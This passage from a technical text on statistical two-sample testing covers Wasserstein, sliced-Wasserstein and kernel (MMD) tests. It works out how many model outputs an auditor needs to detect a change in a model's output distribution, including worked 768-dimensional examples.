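In the 12-dimensional example, the grid with r = ε has 10^12 cells. A sample of 10^8 outputs leaves nearly all of them empty, yet it can reveal a difference through the few cells that contain more than one output. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, use a statistic that adds up

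(X − Y)² − X − Y

over all cells, with a weight for each cell, where X and Y are the numbers of outputs from the two samples. An empty cell or a cell with a single output contributes 0. A cell with two outputs from the same sample contributes 2, and a cell with one from each contributes −2. If P = Q, these two kinds of coincidence are equally likely and the sum is zero on average. If P and Q differ, coincidences within a sample are more common than coincidences between samples, and the sum tends to be positive.

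A sample of n outputs contains about n² pairs. If the distribution is uniform over k cells, both outputs in a pair fall in the same cell with probability 1/k, so the first such matches appear when n is about √k, which is 10^6 here. That many samples are enough to tell whether the distribution differs from a known reference.

Detecting a difference takes more samples when both P and Q are unknown, because coincidences in crowded cells can hide those in the cells where P and Q differ. Suppose half the mass of both distributions lies in the same 10^8 crowded cells, while the other half is spread thinly over about 10^12 cells, and P and Q differ only in the thin cells. With 10^6 outputs per sample and constants dropped, the crowded cells produce about 10^4 coincidences, a number that varies by about 100 between experiments, while the thin cells produce about one. With 10^8 outputs per sample,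 the crowded cells produce 10^8 coincidences, give or take 10^4, and the thin cells produce about 10^4, so the signal is now as large as the noise. In general, this happens at n = k^(2/3). An auditor who knows P avoids the problem by giving the crowded cells less weight.

For a general ℓ1 difference η, the best two-sample test on k categories needs about

max( √k/η², k^(2/3)/η^(4/3) )

samples, and the best test against a known reference needs √k/η².

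### Hard problems inside the cube

Do Ba and colleagues argue that no test can improve much on these exponents, because any test for W1 on the cube can also solve the discrete problem.

1. Take any two distributions over k categories that are either equal or at an ℓ1 distance of 1.
2. Assign each category to its own point on a grid in the cube. The points can be about Δk^(−1/d) apart.
3. If the distributions are equal, they are still equal on the grid. If they differ, half of the mass has to move to another grid point, so W1 is at least ½Δk^(−1/d).
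4. A W1 test with ε set to this value would therefore tell the two cases apart. Since no two-sample test on k categories can do so with fewer than about k^(2/3) samples, the W1 test needs that many too.

Solving for k gives (Δ/2ε)^d categories, so the lower bound is of order (Δ/ε)^(2d/3). If the reference distribution is known, the same argument uses √k instead of k^(2/3), and the exponent becomes d/2.

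The constants leave a wide range of possible sample sizes. In the 12-dimensional example, the upper bound for the grid test is of order (2dΔ/ε)^(2d/3), which is 240^8 or about 10^19. The lower bound is of order 5^8, or about 390,000. The figure of 10^8 shows how the required number of samples grows with d and Δ/ε, but an auditor could not use it to decide how many samples to collect.

These are also worst-case results. For the uniform shift of length 0.05 in 20 dimensions from the previous section, 1.44 million outputs per sample were enough, but for a W1 difference of a twentieth of the side, the worst-case formula gives 20^(40/3), or about 2 × 10^17. The changes that are hard to detect move mass between neighbouring cells in no consistent direction, so averages and other broad features stay the same.

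### The exact rates

Do Ba and colleagues' upper and lower bounds for two-sample testing did not match in dimensions 3 to 5. *Distribution Testing with a Confused Collector* (2023) closed that gap up to logarithmic factors and a constant exponential in d. The exponent is max(2, 2d/3) when both distributions are unknown and max(2, d/2) when one is a known reference.

Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Minimax Wasserstein Testing under Differential Privacy*, removed most of the logarithms. They study tests that also protect the privacy of individual data points, and their rates without the privacy terms settle most of the ordinary problem. Earlier grid tests divided the permitted error probability equally among the grids, whereas Lee and colleagues give more of it to the grids where testing is harder. The smallest W1 difference that a test can reliably detect with n outputs per sample is then of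 the following order, for a cube of side 1:

- for two unknown samples, n^(−1/2) up to three dimensions and n^(−3/(2d)) from four dimensions up;
- for a known reference, n^(−1/2) below four dimensions and n^(−2/d) above four.

The high-dimensional rates are the same for W2, but they start at higher dimensions, above six for two samples and above eight for a known reference. Up to those dimensions, the rate for W2 is n^(−1/4).

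| Dimension d | Error of the estimated distance | Detectable with two samples | Detectable with a known reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 12 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 768 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

*W1 at n = 1,000,000, in units of the side of the cube, with constants dropped.*

Testing whether two distributions differ, instead of estimating how much they differ, helps a good deal in 10 or 12 dimensions, but in 768 dimensions it hardly matters which of the three questions the auditor asks.

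For a known reference in exactly four dimensions, a logarithm remains. A formula from Deng, Li and Wu (2017), in *Wasserstein Identity Testing*, shows where it comes from. Up to logarithms, they found that the cost of testing against a known reference is the largest value, over all scales r from about ε upwards, of

r² √N(r) / ε²,

where N(r) is the number of points, at least r apart, that it takes to come within r of every location. On the cube N(r) is about r^(−d), so the formula becomes r^(2−d/2)/ε². Below four dimensions this is largest at the coarsest scale, and above four it is largest at r = ε. In four dimensions r drops out and every scale is equally hard.

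Earlier proofs of lower bounds used a difference between P and Q at one scale. Lee and colleagues spread the difference over all scales at once, so that the parts add up in W1 while each stays hard to detect. For distributions whose density stays below a fixed bound, they prove that the smallest detectable W1 difference in four dimensions is of order n^(−1/2) (log n)^(1/4), so no test can remove the logarithm. At n = 1,000,000, the logarithm raises the threshold by a factor of only 1.9. Without the density bound, their best test has a factor of log n × log log n, or about 36 at the same n, and the true factor could be anywhere between 1.9 and 36. In other dimensions, bounding the density does not change the rate when the reference distribution is known.

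### Other shapes than a cube

Deng and colleagues' formula applies to any bounded metric space, and Lee and colleagues prove similar bounds for two samples. In both cases, the number of samples needed depends on the covering numbers of the space, not on the number of coordinates. If embeddings with 768 coordinates lie on a smooth 20-dimensional surface, the 20-dimensional rates apply. However, the tests divide that surface into cells, so the auditor has to know where the surface is. The plug-in estimate did not require this.

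The auditor needs even fewer samples when outputs fall into k clusters of diameter at most ε/2 with known centres, a case considered by Do Ba and colleagues. The auditor assigns each output to its nearest centre and tests whether the proportions have changed. If the whole region has diameter D, a W1 difference of ε implies an ℓ1 difference of at least ε/D between the proportions, since movement inside clusters accounts for at most ε/2. With 10 clusters and D/ε = 10, the formula for discrete tests gives about 316 outputs per sample, constants aside, whatever the number of coordinates. Unknown centres add only a modest number of samples, provided the clusters have diameter at most ε/4. If the clusters are much wider than ε, the auditor has to divide them further, and the number of samples again grows exponentially with dimension.

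The region must be limited in some way. Suppose one output in 100,000 moves a distance of 100,000ε. The W1 difference is then ε, but a new sample of 10,000 outputs has a 90% chance of containing none of the outputs that moved. Lee and colleagues use this idea to prove that no test can guarantee detection of a W1 difference in an unbounded space, however large the difference. If the probability of an output far from the centre falls exponentially with distance, the rates for the cube hold again, up to logarithmic factors.

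### Accepting small differences

All of these tests assume that an unchanged system gives exactly P = Q. Real systems nearly always differ slightly, for example because two servers round numbers differently. With enough data, an ordinary test will detect differences too small to matter. In the one-dimensional yardstick, a test with 156,800 outputs per sample has an 80% chance of raising an alarm when an average score has moved by a hundredth of a standard deviation. A tolerant test must accept any difference up to a tolerance t and reject any difference of at least η.

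Canonne and colleagues determined the cost of tolerance for ℓ1 distance on k categories, up to one factor of log k. For two unknown samples it is

max( √k/η², k^(2/3)/η^(4/3) ) + k × max( t/η², (t/η²)² ).

The first term is the number of samples an ordinary test needs, and the second is the number added by tolerance. In their lower bound, the second term is smaller by a factor of log k. The table shows how the required number of samples rises for a million categories and η = 0.5.

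| Tolerance t | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| 0.001 | 25,000 | 29,000 |
| 0.01 | 28,000 | 65,000 |
| 0.1 | 54,000 | 425,000 |
| 0.25 | 98,000 | 1,025,000 |

*Samples from each distribution, with constants dropped.*

A tolerance of 0.001 raises the upper bound by only about 4,000 samples, but one of 0.006 nearly doubles it. When the tolerance is half of η, the test needs close to as many samples as estimating the distance, which takes on the order of k/log k samples for a fixed η. The number of samples added by the tolerance depends on t/η² rather than t/η, so halving both the tolerance and the difference to be detected makes the second term two to four times as large.

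Tolerance takes more samples because a small difference in a few categories can be hard to distinguish from a large difference spread over many. An unweighted coincidence statistic measures the sum of squared differences in probability. Spreading an ℓ1 difference of 0.5 evenly over a million categories gives a sum of 0.5²/1,000,000, or 2.5 × 10^(−7). Moving only 0.035% of the mass from one category to another gives about the same value, with an ℓ1 distance of only 0.0007. The weights in Canonne and colleagues' statistic reduce this problem but cannot remove it. Their lower bound relies on distributions with matching moments, as Niles-Weed and Rigollet's did for the Wasserstein distance.

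For W1 itself, Niles-Weed and Rigollet's lower bound implies that telling a small difference from one a fixed number of times larger takes about as many samples as estimating the distance, even with a known reference. In the 12-dimensional example, tolerating a small difference therefore raises the number of samples a two-sample test needs from 10^8 to about 10^12, ignoring logarithms. Canonne and colleagues' formula suggests how the number might rise between these two values, but it has been proved only for ℓ1 distance.

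### Cheaper kinds of tolerance

The number of samples needed also depends on which small differences the test has to accept. Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright (2017), in *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?*, compared several ways of measuring closeness. One is the χ² divergence of Q from P, which adds up (q − p)²/p over all categories, where p and q are a category's probabilities under P and Q. It is small only if each probability changes little relative to its value under P.

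When the reference distribution is known, a test with this kind of tolerance still needs only the usual order of √k samples. Suppose a harmless change raises or lowers each probability by at most 5% of its value. The χ² divergence is then at most 0.05² = 0.0025, and a test can accept every such change while still detecting an ℓ1 distance of 0.2. If the auditor has only samples from the reference, the same tolerance requires on the order of k/log k samples. The auditor then cannot tell whether a rare category has kept its old probability or become several times more common.

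*Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (Kania, Manole and colleagues, 2025) studies tolerance for a shift in a mean vector, where the number of observations needed is polynomial in the dimension d. It measures the shift by the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates and assumes independent normal noise of equal size in every coordinate. Detecting a shift of size ε takes about d^(3/2)/ε² observations without tolerance. This rises to about d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors, when the tolerance is comparable to ε. At d = 768, that is about 28 times as many observations.

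For an ordinary test, summing the squares of the observed coordinates works as well as summing their absolute values, up to constants. When the test must tolerate some shift, however, the sum of absolute values is better. At 768 dimensions, it can tolerate a shift about five times as large before losing power. If the auditor instead measures the shift by its Euclidean length, testing and estimation have the same rate, so moderate tolerance does not change the order of the number of samples needed.

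### Using the reference model's probabilities

An auditor with access to the reference model may be able to get probabilities from it as well as samples. Canonne, Pote and Sarkar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models*, asked whether a collection of computer programs came mostly from one particular language model. Comparing samples of whole programs is hopeless with about 50,000 possible tokens at each position, but many language models can also report the probability of any given text.

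Their tool, Anubis, sorts the programs into buckets by their probability under the reference model, with each bucket covering a factor of two. It does the same with fresh programs from the reference model, then compares the cumulative share of programs up to each bucket. Programs of 100 tokens need about 1,560 buckets, but this barely affects how many samples are needed, because the buckets are ordered and Anubis compares cumulative shares. With 2,000 programs, all the cumulative shares are within about 0.03 of their true values 95% of the time. Anubis also looks for differences within each bucket.

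In experiments with DeepSeek-Coder, CodeGemma and Stable-Code, Anubis used about 2,000 programs to distinguish collections drawn mostly from the reference model from collections drawn mostly from a different model. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly at least 90% of the time when the reference model's share of programs differed by at least 70 percentage points between them. The tolerance is therefore generous, but the difference to be detected is very large.

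The theorem behind Anubis does not explain this success, because the sample size it requires grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible texts. That square root is about 10^235 for texts of 100 tokens. The experiments probably worked because the models differ in how probable their programs are under the reference model, which the buckets show directly. If a change did not alter the distribution of those probabilities, only the comparison within buckets could detect it. That comparison depends on the same program appearing more than once, which is rare among 2,000 long programs.

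## A small shift in one of 768 directions

We learn little from worst-case rates about how many outputs it takes to detect one particular change. A shift of the mean is simple enough to work out in full. Suppose reference outputs are vectors with 768 coordinates, each an independent standard normal variable. New outputs follow the same distribution, except that a vector v of length 0.5 is added to each one. The mean moves by half a standard deviation along v, and the distribution is unchanged in every perpendicular direction.

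The shift is small compared with the spread of the outputs. A typical vector has length √768 ≈ 27.7, and two typical vectors lie √1536 ≈ 39.2 apart. Someone who knew both distributions exactly and saw a single output could guess its source correctly only 60% of the time.

The sample sizes below are the number of outputs each sample needs for a test at the 5% significance level to have 80% power. They were calculated for this example, some with published formulas, and not measured in an experiment.

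### A known direction, or a known set of coordinates

An auditor who knows the direction of v, perhaps from an earlier incident, can project each output onto it and compare the two averages. The one-dimensional formula then gives 15.68/0.25, or 63 outputs, and the other 767 dimensions don't affect that number.

Without that knowledge, the auditor could test every coordinate separately. At a level of 5% each, 768 tests would produce 38 false alarms on average, so the tests need a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/768, or 0.000065. The probability of at least one false alarm is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, so it stays below 5% even if the coordinates depend on each other. The threshold moves from 1.96 to 3.99 standard errors. If v lies along one of the coordinates,

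n = 2(3.99 + 0.84)²/0.25 ≈ 187.

Searching 768 coordinates instead of one therefore triples the number of outputs needed. The threshold rises very slowly with the number of tests, so even searching a million coordinates would take about 317 outputs.

The method does much worse when v is spread over many coordinates. If v is spread evenly over all 768, each coordinate moves by only 0.5/√768, or 0.018 standard deviations.

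| Coordinates that share the shift | Outputs per sample |
|---|---|
| 1 | 187 |
| 10 | 700 |
| 100 | 2,700 |
| 768 | 7,800 |

*Bonferroni test, total shift of length 0.5 spread evenly.*

These figures count an alarm on any coordinate as a detection, which is why the last one isn't larger. There is often no reason to expect a shift in a neural network's output vectors to line up with the coordinates. Rotating the space would keep all distances between outputs the same, but could move a shift from the first row of the table to the last.

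A permutation test with 999 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 0.001, so no single coordinate could pass a threshold of 0.000065. The auditor would need at least 15,359 shuffles. It is easier to run one permutation test with the largest coordinate difference as the statistic, which also accounts for any correlation between coordinates.

### The squared length of the mean difference

The squared distance between the two sample means, ‖x̄ − ȳ‖², treats all directions alike. If nothing has changed, each coordinate contributes 2/n on average, so the total averages 1536/n, with a standard deviation of √(8 × 768)/n, or about 78.4/n. The shift adds ‖v‖² = 0.25 to this average.

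Only large values count as evidence of a shift, so the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above the average. For 80% power, the shift has to exceed the threshold by another 0.84 standard deviations:

0.25 = (1.645 + 0.84) × 78.4/n, which gives n ≈ 780.

The statistic varies slightly more when there is a shift. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues, 2015) gives a power formula that includes this extra noise, which raises the required sample size to about 812. In d dimensions, with standard deviations of 1 and a small shift v, the required sample size is roughly 7√d/‖v‖², so quadrupling d doubles it.

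Ramdas and colleagues also show that, for normal outputs with the same variance in every direction, no test can improve on this power in the worst case over all directions of v, apart from an error that vanishes as d grows. An auditor who knows nothing about the direction must therefore collect about 13 times as many outputs as one who knows it exactly. The Bonferroni test needs only 187 outputs in its best case, which is consistent with the theorem because it needs 7,800 when the shift is spread out. It is the better choice if the shift is split equally among no more than about a dozen coordinates.

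With 812 outputs per sample, the auditor can detect the shift but still has little idea of its direction. The difference between the sample means has a length of about 1.46, most of which is noise, and typically makes an angle of about 70 degrees with v. The noise shrinks to the length of v only when n reaches 6,144.

The classical test for a difference in means, Hotelling's test, first rescales the data by the inverse of their estimated covariance matrix. This helps in low dimensions because it gives less weight to noisy directions. In 768 dimensions, the matrix has about 295,000 distinct entries, and with fewer than 385 outputs per sample it has no inverse. Even with 812 outputs per sample, errors in the estimated matrix would reduce the power from 80% to a little over half. Ramdas and colleagues cite a 1996 result by Bai and Saranadasa that the power of Hotelling's test falls to its false-alarm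 rate as the number of dimensions approaches the number of observations. The squared length avoids this problem because it doesn't use the covariance matrix.

Leaving it out increases the required sample size when some coordinates vary much more than others. Suppose 20 of the 768 coordinates have a standard deviation of 3, and v is zero in those coordinates. The required sample then rises from 812 to about 1,400. Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation removes most of this increase and requires estimating only 768 numbers.

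### Random directions

Projecting onto a random direction instead of the known one also reduces the problem to one dimension, but almost none of the shift remains. Projecting onto a direction at angle φ to v leaves a shift of 0.5 cos φ standard deviations. The squared cosines of the angles between v and 768 mutually perpendicular axes add up to 1, so cos² φ averages 1/768 for a random direction. At that value the shift is 0.018 standard deviations, and by the one-dimensional formula, detecting it takes about 48,000 outputs.

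The estimate of 48,000 outputs is optimistic because most random directions have a squared cosine below the mean. Tran and Schreuder give the exact distribution of the squared cosine, which is strongly skewed. Its median is less than half its mean, so half of all directions would need more than 106,000 outputs. Averaged over random directions, the probability of detecting the shift with 48,000 outputs is only 51%. Raising it to 80% takes about 360,000.

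Several directions are better than one. If the auditor projects onto 100 random perpendicular directions and computes the squared length of the mean difference there, the projection keeps only about 100/768 of ‖v‖², but it also reduces the noise. The required sample is about 2,400. With all 768 directions it is 812 again, so random projection only loses information in this example. It can be more useful when the outputs are correlated. Tran and Schreuder mention a method by Lopes and colleagues that projects onto a few random directions and then applies Hotelling's test, which works properly when there are few dimensions.

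### The plug-in Wasserstein distance

The true W2 distance between P and Q is 0.5, since moving every vector by −v turns Q back into P and no plan is cheaper. The distance between two samples is far larger. For samples of equal size, its square splits exactly into two parts:

W2²(samples) = ‖x̄ − ȳ‖² + W2²(centred samples),

where centring means subtracting each sample's own mean. As with the uniform shift considered earlier, this changes the average squared distance of every pairing by the same amount, here ‖x̄ − ȳ‖², so the best pairing stays the best.

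The first part is the statistic that needed 812 outputs. At that sample size it is about 1.9 without the shift and 2.1 with it. The second part is between 1,300 and 1,540. Random pairing would give an average of about 1,536, and pairing every output with its nearest neighbour in the other sample, if that were possible, would lower it to about 1,300. Adding v to every new output doesn't change the second part, because centring removes v. The shift therefore adds 0.25 to a squared distance of roughly 1,500.

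The alarm threshold allows for a large constant, but the second part also varies. With 812 outputs per sample, its standard deviation across experiments is nearly 2, about eight times the shift's contribution. Most of this variation comes from chance differences in the vectors' lengths. An auditor who sets the threshold by drawing repeatedly from the reference model would need a few hundred thousand outputs. A permutation test removes much of this noise because the pooled vectors have the same total squared length in every shuffle. It cannot remove the variation in how well the two samples happen to pair up, which is also unrelated to v.

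For a pure shift of the mean, the plug-in W2 distance is a good statistic with a lot of noise added. An auditor would compute the second part only to look for changes in the shape of the distribution, and it detects those poorly too in 768 dimensions.

### The sliced Wasserstein distance

The sliced Wasserstein distance keeps the idea of moving mass but applies it only in one dimension. For a unit vector θ, let P_θ be the distribution of the inner product θ·X when X has distribution P. Then

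SW_p(P, Q)^p = average over all θ of W_p(P_θ, Q_θ)^p.

In practice, the average is over L random directions. Each one-dimensional distance is easy to compute for samples of equal size, because the best plan pairs the two samples' values in sorted order, smallest with smallest and so on.

In the example, P_θ and Q_θ are normal distributions with variance 1 whose means differ by v·θ, so the distance between them is |v·θ|. Averaging the squares gives

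SW2(P, Q) = 0.5/√768 ≈ 0.018.

The order-1 version is slightly smaller, at 0.0144. For any change, SW2 is at most W2/√768, because a transport plan in the full space also moves mass in every projection, and the squared movement averaged over projections is 1/768 of the original.

The sliced distance is popular because its sampling error avoids the curse of dimensionality. In this example, the W1 distance between two unchanged samples is about 1.8/√n in any one projection, whether the original vectors have 3 coordinates or 768. But the distance to be detected does depend on dimension. Here it has shrunk by a factor of √768 or more, so n has to reach about 16,000 before the sampling error falls to 0.0144.

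A test based on the sliced distance can need far fewer than 16,000 outputs, because averaging over directions partly cancels the noise. For W2, the exact split into a mean part and a centred part also holds in each projection. Averaged over all directions, the mean part is the squared-length statistic ‖x̄ − ȳ‖² divided by 768, and the centred part varies little. A sliced W2 test with enough directions should therefore need close to 812 outputs, though with only one direction it has the problems of a single random projection.

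Tran and Schreuder's simulations are consistent with this. They compared two samples of 140 normal vectors in 60 dimensions with different means. The power of the sliced test rose steadily with the number of directions, but more directions required more computation. With 70, 140 or 280 directions, the test was still less powerful than kernel tests on shifts of this kind.

In October 2025, Tran and Schreuder gave the first proof that a permutation test based on the sliced distance has the best possible rate. Suppose that all outputs lie in a ball of radius D, and that the number of random directions is at least proportional to n. The test then has the required power whenever

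SW_p(P, Q)^p ≥ C/√n,

and no test can guarantee detection at a smaller order than n^(−1/2). The separation here is the sliced distance itself, raised to the power p. For p = 2, this means that the smallest SW2 the theorem covers shrinks only as n^(−1/4). The result does not say that a test can detect every W1 difference at the rate n^(−1/2), which the lower bounds for the cube rule out. Changes that are hard to detect in W1 simply have a tiny sliced distance.

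The constant C matters a great deal in high dimension. It is proportional to D^p, and a ball that holds nearly all of the example's vectors has a radius of about 30. Normal vectors are unbounded, so the theorem applies only after cutting off the few longer ones. With p = 1, 999 shuffles and as many directions as outputs, the constants in the proof give a guaranteed sample size of about 1.6 billion, roughly two million times what the squared-length test needs.

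The proof that no test can do better uses two distributions on the same pair of points, one with equal weights and one with slightly unequal weights. For a fixed distance between the points, the SW1 distance between the distributions shrinks as 1/√d, and so does the constant in the lower bound, but not the constant in the upper bound. The bounds depend on n in the same way, but the smallest detectable distance is known only to within a factor of about √d, or 28 in this example.

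### Maximum mean discrepancy

Kernel tests avoid projections. A kernel k(x, y) is a function that measures how similar two outputs are, and a common choice is the Gaussian kernel

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ²).

It equals 1 for identical outputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a scale set by the bandwidth γ. Every valid kernel corresponds to a list of features, possibly infinitely long, such that k(x, y) is the inner product of the features of x with those of y. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between the average features under P and the average features under Q. Expanding the square removes the features and leaves only the kernel:

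MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y),

where X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q. It compares the similarity within each distribution with the similarity between them.

MMD can detect a difference between P and Q even when their means are equal, as in the earlier example with all of P at 0 and Q split equally between −1 and 1. With γ = 1, two draws from P have similarity 1. Two draws from Q are identical half the time and otherwise 2 apart, so their average similarity is 0.51. A draw from P and one from Q are always 1 apart and have similarity 0.37. MMD² is therefore 1 + 0.51 − 0.74 = 0.77. With the Gaussian kernel and many others, MMD is zero only if P = Q. With the linear kernel, the inner product x·y, MMD² is just the squared distance between the means.

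To estimate MMD², the auditor replaces each expectation with an average over pairs of sampled outputs. Leaving out the pairs that match an output with itself makes the estimate unbiased. Since the calculation uses only the similarities between outputs, it also works for strings and other outputs that aren't vectors.

### Do kernel tests escape the curse?

*On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) argued that kernel tests and closely related tests based on pairwise distances do not work well in high dimension. Many researchers had believed for some years that they did, and the paper traced this belief to several sources.

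One source was a theorem about estimation. If the kernel never exceeds 1 and both samples have size n, then with 95% probability the estimate of MMD² is within 18.8/√n of the true value, whatever the dimension. But a small estimation error helps only if the true value is large by comparison, and the bound doesn't show whether it is. In the example, with γ at the typical distance of 39.2, the true MMD² is about 0.00012, while the bound at n = 812 is 0.66. Shrinking the bound to 0.00012 would take 25 billion outputs per sample, so it is useless for showing either that the test's power is high or that it is low.

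Reddi and colleagues point out that estimating MMD takes less data than deciding whether its true value is zero. The estimate is accurate in every dimension, but the decision becomes harder as the dimension grows. People had carried over the opposite intuition from simpler problems, such as estimating the mean of a normal distribution, where finding the mean takes more data than deciding whether it is zero.

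The remaining source was the choice of simulations. A researcher studying the effect of dimension has to choose how the difference between P and Q changes as coordinates are added. In one published experiment, the mean moved by 1 in every coordinate, and power hardly fell as the dimension grew. Power fell quickly in another, where the mean moved by 1 in a single coordinate. The total shift in the first experiment grows as √d, so the problem becomes easier with every added coordinate. If each of the 768 coordinates in the running example moved by 0.5, the formula for the squared-length test would give a required size of about one output per sample, fewer than the four a permutation test needs to raise an alarm.

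Reddi and colleagues proposed comparing a test's power across dimensions only on "fair" alternatives, meaning pairs P and Q whose Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence stays the same as d grows. This divergence is the average log ratio of the two densities, and it limits how well any test can separate them. In the example, it is ‖v‖²/2 = 0.125 regardless of the number of unchanged coordinates. In their simulations, kernel tests lost power as d grew on every fair alternative they tried, including shifted normal distributions, shifted Laplace distributions (which have heavier tails) and normal distributions with a different variance in one coordinate.

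### The bandwidth

The results also depend on γ. The usual choice is the median of all pairwise distances between outputs, which is about 39.2 in the example. In high dimensions, nearly all pairs are about equally far apart, so this choice puts almost every kernel value near exp(−1), or about 0.37.

If γ is much smaller, nearly all kernel values are close to zero and the estimate depends on a few unusually close pairs. With 812 outputs per sample, the shift raises the MMD² estimate by 2.6 standard deviations under the median rule. The increase is still 2.0 standard deviations at γ = 10, but it is 0.1 at γ = 5, where the test has essentially no power.

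If γ is much larger than the typical distance, the kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/γ²) is approximately 1 − ‖x − y‖²/γ². Like the Sinkhorn divergence with a large ε, MMD² then reduces to the squared distance between the means, multiplied by 2/γ², so the kernel test becomes the squared-length test. Increasing γ further only rescales the statistic, which doesn't affect a permutation test.

Ramdas and colleagues proved that if the bandwidth grows faster than the median distance as the dimension increases, the Gaussian kernel test has the same power against a shift of the mean as the squared-length test, whatever the exact bandwidth. The theorem assumes that both distributions have the same, reasonably balanced covariance, that the shift is not too large, and that n does not grow too fast relative to d. They conjecture the same result for a bandwidth exactly at the median, and their simulations support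 it.

The median rule can make the bandwidth too small. For Laplace distributions with a Laplace kernel, which decays more slowly than the Gaussian, Reddi and colleagues found that much larger bandwidths gave the test more power. They also calculated that in this case MMD² shrinks exponentially with the dimension d under the median rule, but only polynomially with a bandwidth proportional to d.

### How fast the power falls

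The kernel test should therefore need about 812 outputs in the running example, like the squared-length test. The following figures are for the same shift of 0.5, with only the number of coordinates changed.

| Dimension d | Power with 812 outputs per sample | Outputs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.9% | 310 |
| 768 | 80% | 812 |
| 4,096 | 31% | 1,830 |
| 10,000 | 18% | 2,850 |

*Gaussian kernel test with a large bandwidth, from Ramdas and colleagues' power formula.*

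Reddi and colleagues were right that power falls as the number of coordinates, d, grows, but their explanation overstates the difficulty. They attribute the fall to MMD² shrinking as 1/d at best while the KL divergence stays constant, which makes MMD² harder to tell from zero. But the noise shrinks too. As the distances between outputs become more alike, the kernel values vary less, and the standard deviation of the estimate falls as 1/√d. The ratio of MMD² to that standard deviation therefore falls only as 1/√d, and the required sample grows as √d. Going from 100 to 10,000 coordinates multiplies the required sample by about nine.

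This sample requirement is mild compared with the exponential rates for the Wasserstein distance. Ramdas and colleagues' lower bound implies that an auditor who doesn't know the direction of the shift can't avoid it. They call kernel tests a "free lunch" because they match a test designed for shifts of the mean and can also detect other changes.

They do so only if the auditor compares all pairs of outputs. Because the number of pairs grows as n², there are faster versions for large samples, but Ramdas and colleagues show that these lose power. The fastest uses each output in only one comparison and, in the running example, would need about 600,000 outputs per sample instead of 812. Comparing all pairs among 1,624 outputs takes only about 1.3 million kernel evaluations, so the computation saved here would not justify collecting so many more outputs.

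### Changes that leave the mean alone

Kernel tests have some power to detect shifts that tests of the mean cannot detect. Tran and Schreuder simulated normal vectors in 60 dimensions and multiplied the standard deviation of two coordinates by 2.7. The linear kernel failed because the means were equal, while the Gaussian kernel, the Laplace kernel and the sliced Wasserstein test all detected the change with similar power. In five dimensions, they compared points spread over the surface of a ball with points spread through its interior. The Laplace kernel did best, and the sliced test clearly beat the Gaussian kernel. The median rule probably made the Gaussian kernel's bandwidth too wide to resolve the sharp difference in radius.

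In 768 dimensions this extra power can be very weak. In one of the fair alternatives that Reddi and colleagues studied, a single coordinate has variance 4 instead of 1. An auditor who knew which coordinate had changed would need fewer than 20 outputs per sample to detect this. A Gaussian kernel test with the median bandwidth would need about 22,000. The change is large in that coordinate but barely alters the distances between outputs, and random differences between the sample means obscure it.

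Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, identified what such tests can still see. They studied the energy distance,

2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖,

which is a form of MMD with a kernel built from the ordinary distance. Up to a constant, it is also an average over projections, because it adds up the squared differences between the cumulative distributions in every direction. In theory it is zero only if P = Q. Chakraborty and Zhang show that when the dimension is high, it effectively detects only a difference in the means or in the total variance, summed over all coordinates.

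A change that preserves both can be very large and still be hard for the kernel test to detect. Suppose the variance rises by 20% in half of the 768 coordinates and falls by 20% in the other half. The KL divergence is 7.8, more than 60 times that of the mean shift. An auditor who knew which half was which could subtract the sum of squares over one half from the sum over the other. This difference would move by 3.9 standard deviations, so a single new output would usually reveal the change. The Gaussian kernel test, again with the median bandwidth, would need about 9,700 outputs per sample.

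Chakraborty and Zhang address this by redefining the distance between two outputs. They divide the coordinates into small groups, measure the distance within each group, and combine the results so that differences within a group don't disappear into the total. The resulting test can detect a change in the distribution of any group, requires computation that grows only linearly with the dimension, and needs no shuffling. In high dimension it remains insensitive to changes in the dependence between groups, so its power depends on how the auditor groups the coordinates.

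## A shift in a few unknown directions

In the previous section's main example, only the mean of the outputs moved. A retrained model might instead spread its outputs more widely in some direction, or split one cluster into two, without changing the rest of each vector. An auditor who knew which k directions had changed could project the outputs onto them. Niles-Weed and Rigollet asked how much a small k helps when nobody knows the directions.

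### The spiked transport model

Their spiked transport model fixes a k-dimensional subspace U, called the spike, and writes

reference output = X + Z,  new output = Y + Z,

where X and Y lie in U and can have any distributions. Z is perpendicular to U, independent of X and Y, and has the same distribution in both samples. The earlier mean shift fits this model with k = 1, and U is then the line through v.

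Since Z has the same distribution in both samples, the best transport plan can leave that part of each vector in place and move mass only within U. The Wasserstein distance between P and Q therefore equals the distance between their projections onto U. No other k-dimensional projection gives a larger distance, because projecting never moves two points further apart. Niles-Weed and Rigollet's estimator, Wasserstein projection pursuit, is the largest Wasserstein distance between the projected samples over all sets of k perpendicular directions.

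For k = 1, the maximum is the max-sliced Wasserstein distance. In the earlier example, this distance between the true distributions is 0.5, the full length of the shift, whereas averaging over all directions gives only 0.018.

### What the search costs

For any order p between 1 and 2, Niles-Weed and Rigollet prove that the average error of projection pursuit is at most

c_k σ ( r_k(n) + √(d log n / n) ).

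Here r_k(n) is the sampling rate of the Wasserstein distance given earlier, with k in place of d. The constant c_k depends on k but not on d. For W1, σ limits the tails of 1-Lipschitz scores, as before. Higher-order Wasserstein distances need a stricter condition.

The number of coordinates d appears only in the term √(d log n / n), which comes from having to search for the directions. The table compares this term with the k-dimensional rate.

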